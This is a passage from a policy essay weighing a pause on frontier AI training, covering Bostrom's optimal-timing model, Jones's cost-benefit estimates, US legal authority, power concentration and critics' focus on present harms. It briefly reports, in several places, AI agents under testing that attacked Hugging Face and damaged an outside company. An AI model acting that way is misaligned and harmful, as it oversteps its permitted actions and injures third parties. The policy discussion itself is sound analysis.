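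Their result also depends on the assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use, which generally favours faster adoption, particularly when firms can reverse it. The sepsis tool supports this assumption, because internal tests had not revealed that it would miss most cases in hospitals. The agents' attack on Hugging Face shows the risk of relying on real use, since people learned what the agents would do only after the agents had attacked another company.

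### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against a long delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing. That would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400, so launching it at once would increase life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were 97%. If people gained only 20 years, launching would increase life expectancy only if that chance were below 33%.

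He then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which the risk falls. Society should wait until the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay in the basic version of the model.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
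|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. These results don't rule out a pause of a few months or years, and many of them support one.

The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, which gives the right average lifespan if the rate never changes. But the current rate is about 0.75%, the figure Carlsmith uses, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eight months is therefore far too short, though 11 years is somewhat too long because the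 death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept a longer delay. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. A halt to training today would be earlier than he advises. A rule that held back a finished model, even from use inside the company, would be closer to his recommendation. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still calls the position of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's late pause would help him only if developers recognised the dangerous stage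 in time and were still able to stop.

A pause would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Jones similarly finds that people with low consumption should accept more risk. But these groups would also face the danger, and nobody has asked most of them whether they accept it.

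### A year's delay in numbers

A simplified calculation can compare a year's lost benefit with a reduction in risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. It puts yearly consumption at $56,000 a person and assumes a 40-year-old has about 40 years left.

If AI would add 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, the higher of the two rates that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a one-year delay would leave each person's consumption about 1.8% lower in every later year. At today's consumption, that is about $1,000 a year, or $40,000 over 40 years. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, since $40,000 is 0.4% of $10 million.

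The table repeats the calculation for their lower rate and for Jones's scenario of 10% growth instead of 2%. In the last column, AI would also halve a yearly death rate of 1%, so a year's delay raises each person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points.

| Growth that AI would add | Cost of a year's delay per person | Reduction in risk needed | Reduction needed if AI would also halve the death rate |
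|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points a year | $13,000 | 0.13 points | 0.63 points |
| 1.8 points a year | $40,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 8 points a year | $179,000 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |

The loss from a three-month delay is about a quarter as large. In the middle case without medical gains, the delay would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a hundredth of the risk if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a tenth if it is 1%. In the most favourable case for AI, the same delay would have to remove about 6% of a 10% risk, or 57% of a 1% risk.

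These figures ignore discounting and count a dollar as equally valuable however rich people become. Both simplifications exaggerate the cost of delay. The calculation can favour waiting even though it leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general.

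Spending on safety might reduce the risk at a lower cost than a pause. Jones's central estimate is that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk of extinction, if that risk is 1% and spending could remove half of it. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. But Jones is guessing how much spending would reduce the risk, and some research takes time regardless of funding. A government could also combine spending with a pause, for example by requiring companies to fund safety research while it lasts.

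### Whether Washington could order one

Villasenor argued in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear authority to stop the training of large models. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists partly to protect competition, whereas a moratorium would make companies stop and restart together. Congress has broad but limited power over interstate commerce. He also thought there was a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives companies a right to train models on lawfully obtained data.

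Some supporters of a halt take these problems seriously, including Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that authority for restrictions must come from Congress, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. They warn that secrecy rules for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. Limits on releasing open models or selling model access could face the same objection.

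A cap on training compute would therefore be easier to defend than the draft treaty's restrictions on research into better training methods. This is a problem for supporters of a long pause, because without limits on research, a fixed cap gradually stops working as training methods improve.

President Trump has not claimed a general power to stop training. His executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. The law firm Haug Partners thinks the president may need new legislation to make companies take part.

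In practice, the government has also used export controls to apply pressure. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used those controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal authority for the department's action plausible but the facts unclear. Export law restricts foreigners' access to a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping Americans from training a model in the United States, but it can still disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers.

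Courts could impose a halt without waiting for Congress. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Subscribers had already sued most of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. An order against OpenAI alone would have all the drawbacks of a unilateral pause.

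Villasenor's practical objections are weaker than his legal ones. He thought a moratorium would have to rely on companies to report on themselves, because computing power was "readily accessible" and had endless legitimate uses. That is true of small training runs, but a frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies own. He also asked who would define and measure the size of a forbidden system. A compute threshold addresses this reasonably well for pretraining, but much less well for post-training.

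### Who would gain power

A freeze could protect the companies that were ahead when it began, if its cap on training computation was too low for others to catch up. The draft treaty would let companies keep running models such as Grok-3, which took about 460 times the computation the treaty would allow for training a new model. A start-up could not legally train a rival that large, so it would have to wait for better methods or build on someone else's model. The protected companies would also have a reason to keep the cap. Finke warns that some might spend money to keep an agreement in force even after AI development had become safe.

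Governments could gain power as well. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause would require a strong apparatus of control that could push a country towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies into the military, reducing transparency and increasing the risk that leaders would use AI to seize power. An international ban without such exemptions might avoid this, but if it outlasted its purpose, development could not continue anywhere.

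Groups with different politics already worry about the powers officials are using. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI companies, which puts protected expression at risk. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework the White House could use to review models. The progressive Center for American Progress wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it.

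These are good reasons to write a moratorium carefully, but not decisive objections to one. Officials took two models away from every customer in June 2026 without a moratorium law. A statute with published criteria, an end date and a right of appeal could give them less discretion than they have now. Leaving development alone also concentrates power, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. The danger from the state is greatest with an indefinite worldwide ban, which would need the most surveillance and last the longest.

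### Harms that would continue

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the 2023 letter within days for emphasising speculative risks and neglecting real ones, such as people relying on inaccurate tools and chatbots leaking personal data. They favoured regulating products and how companies use them.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected too. To support its case, the letter had cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. They replied that the harm came from companies' present actions, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, label AI-generated content and answer for what their products do.

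A training pause would leave most harms from existing AI systems in place. A biased hiring tool would keep rejecting applicants, and a chatbot that gave bad medical advice would keep giving it, unless the companies responsible used the pause to fix them. A pause could make such harms more common if companies used the chips freed from training to serve more customers.

It is less clear that the letter made these problems harder to solve. The critics' demands for labelling and accountability resembled recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's own follow-up paper. Florida's request to the court covers both kinds of danger, since it would also keep children off ChatGPT. Still, legislators have limited time, and a campaign for a pause can use up goodwill. Bostrom points out that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing the people who made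 them.

Present and future harms have also become harder to separate since 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage to an outside company while they were still being tested. Product rules like those Narayanan and Kapoor favour would not have covered the agents, because no customer was using them. A halt to training and testing would have prevented that attack, but would not have helped a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.
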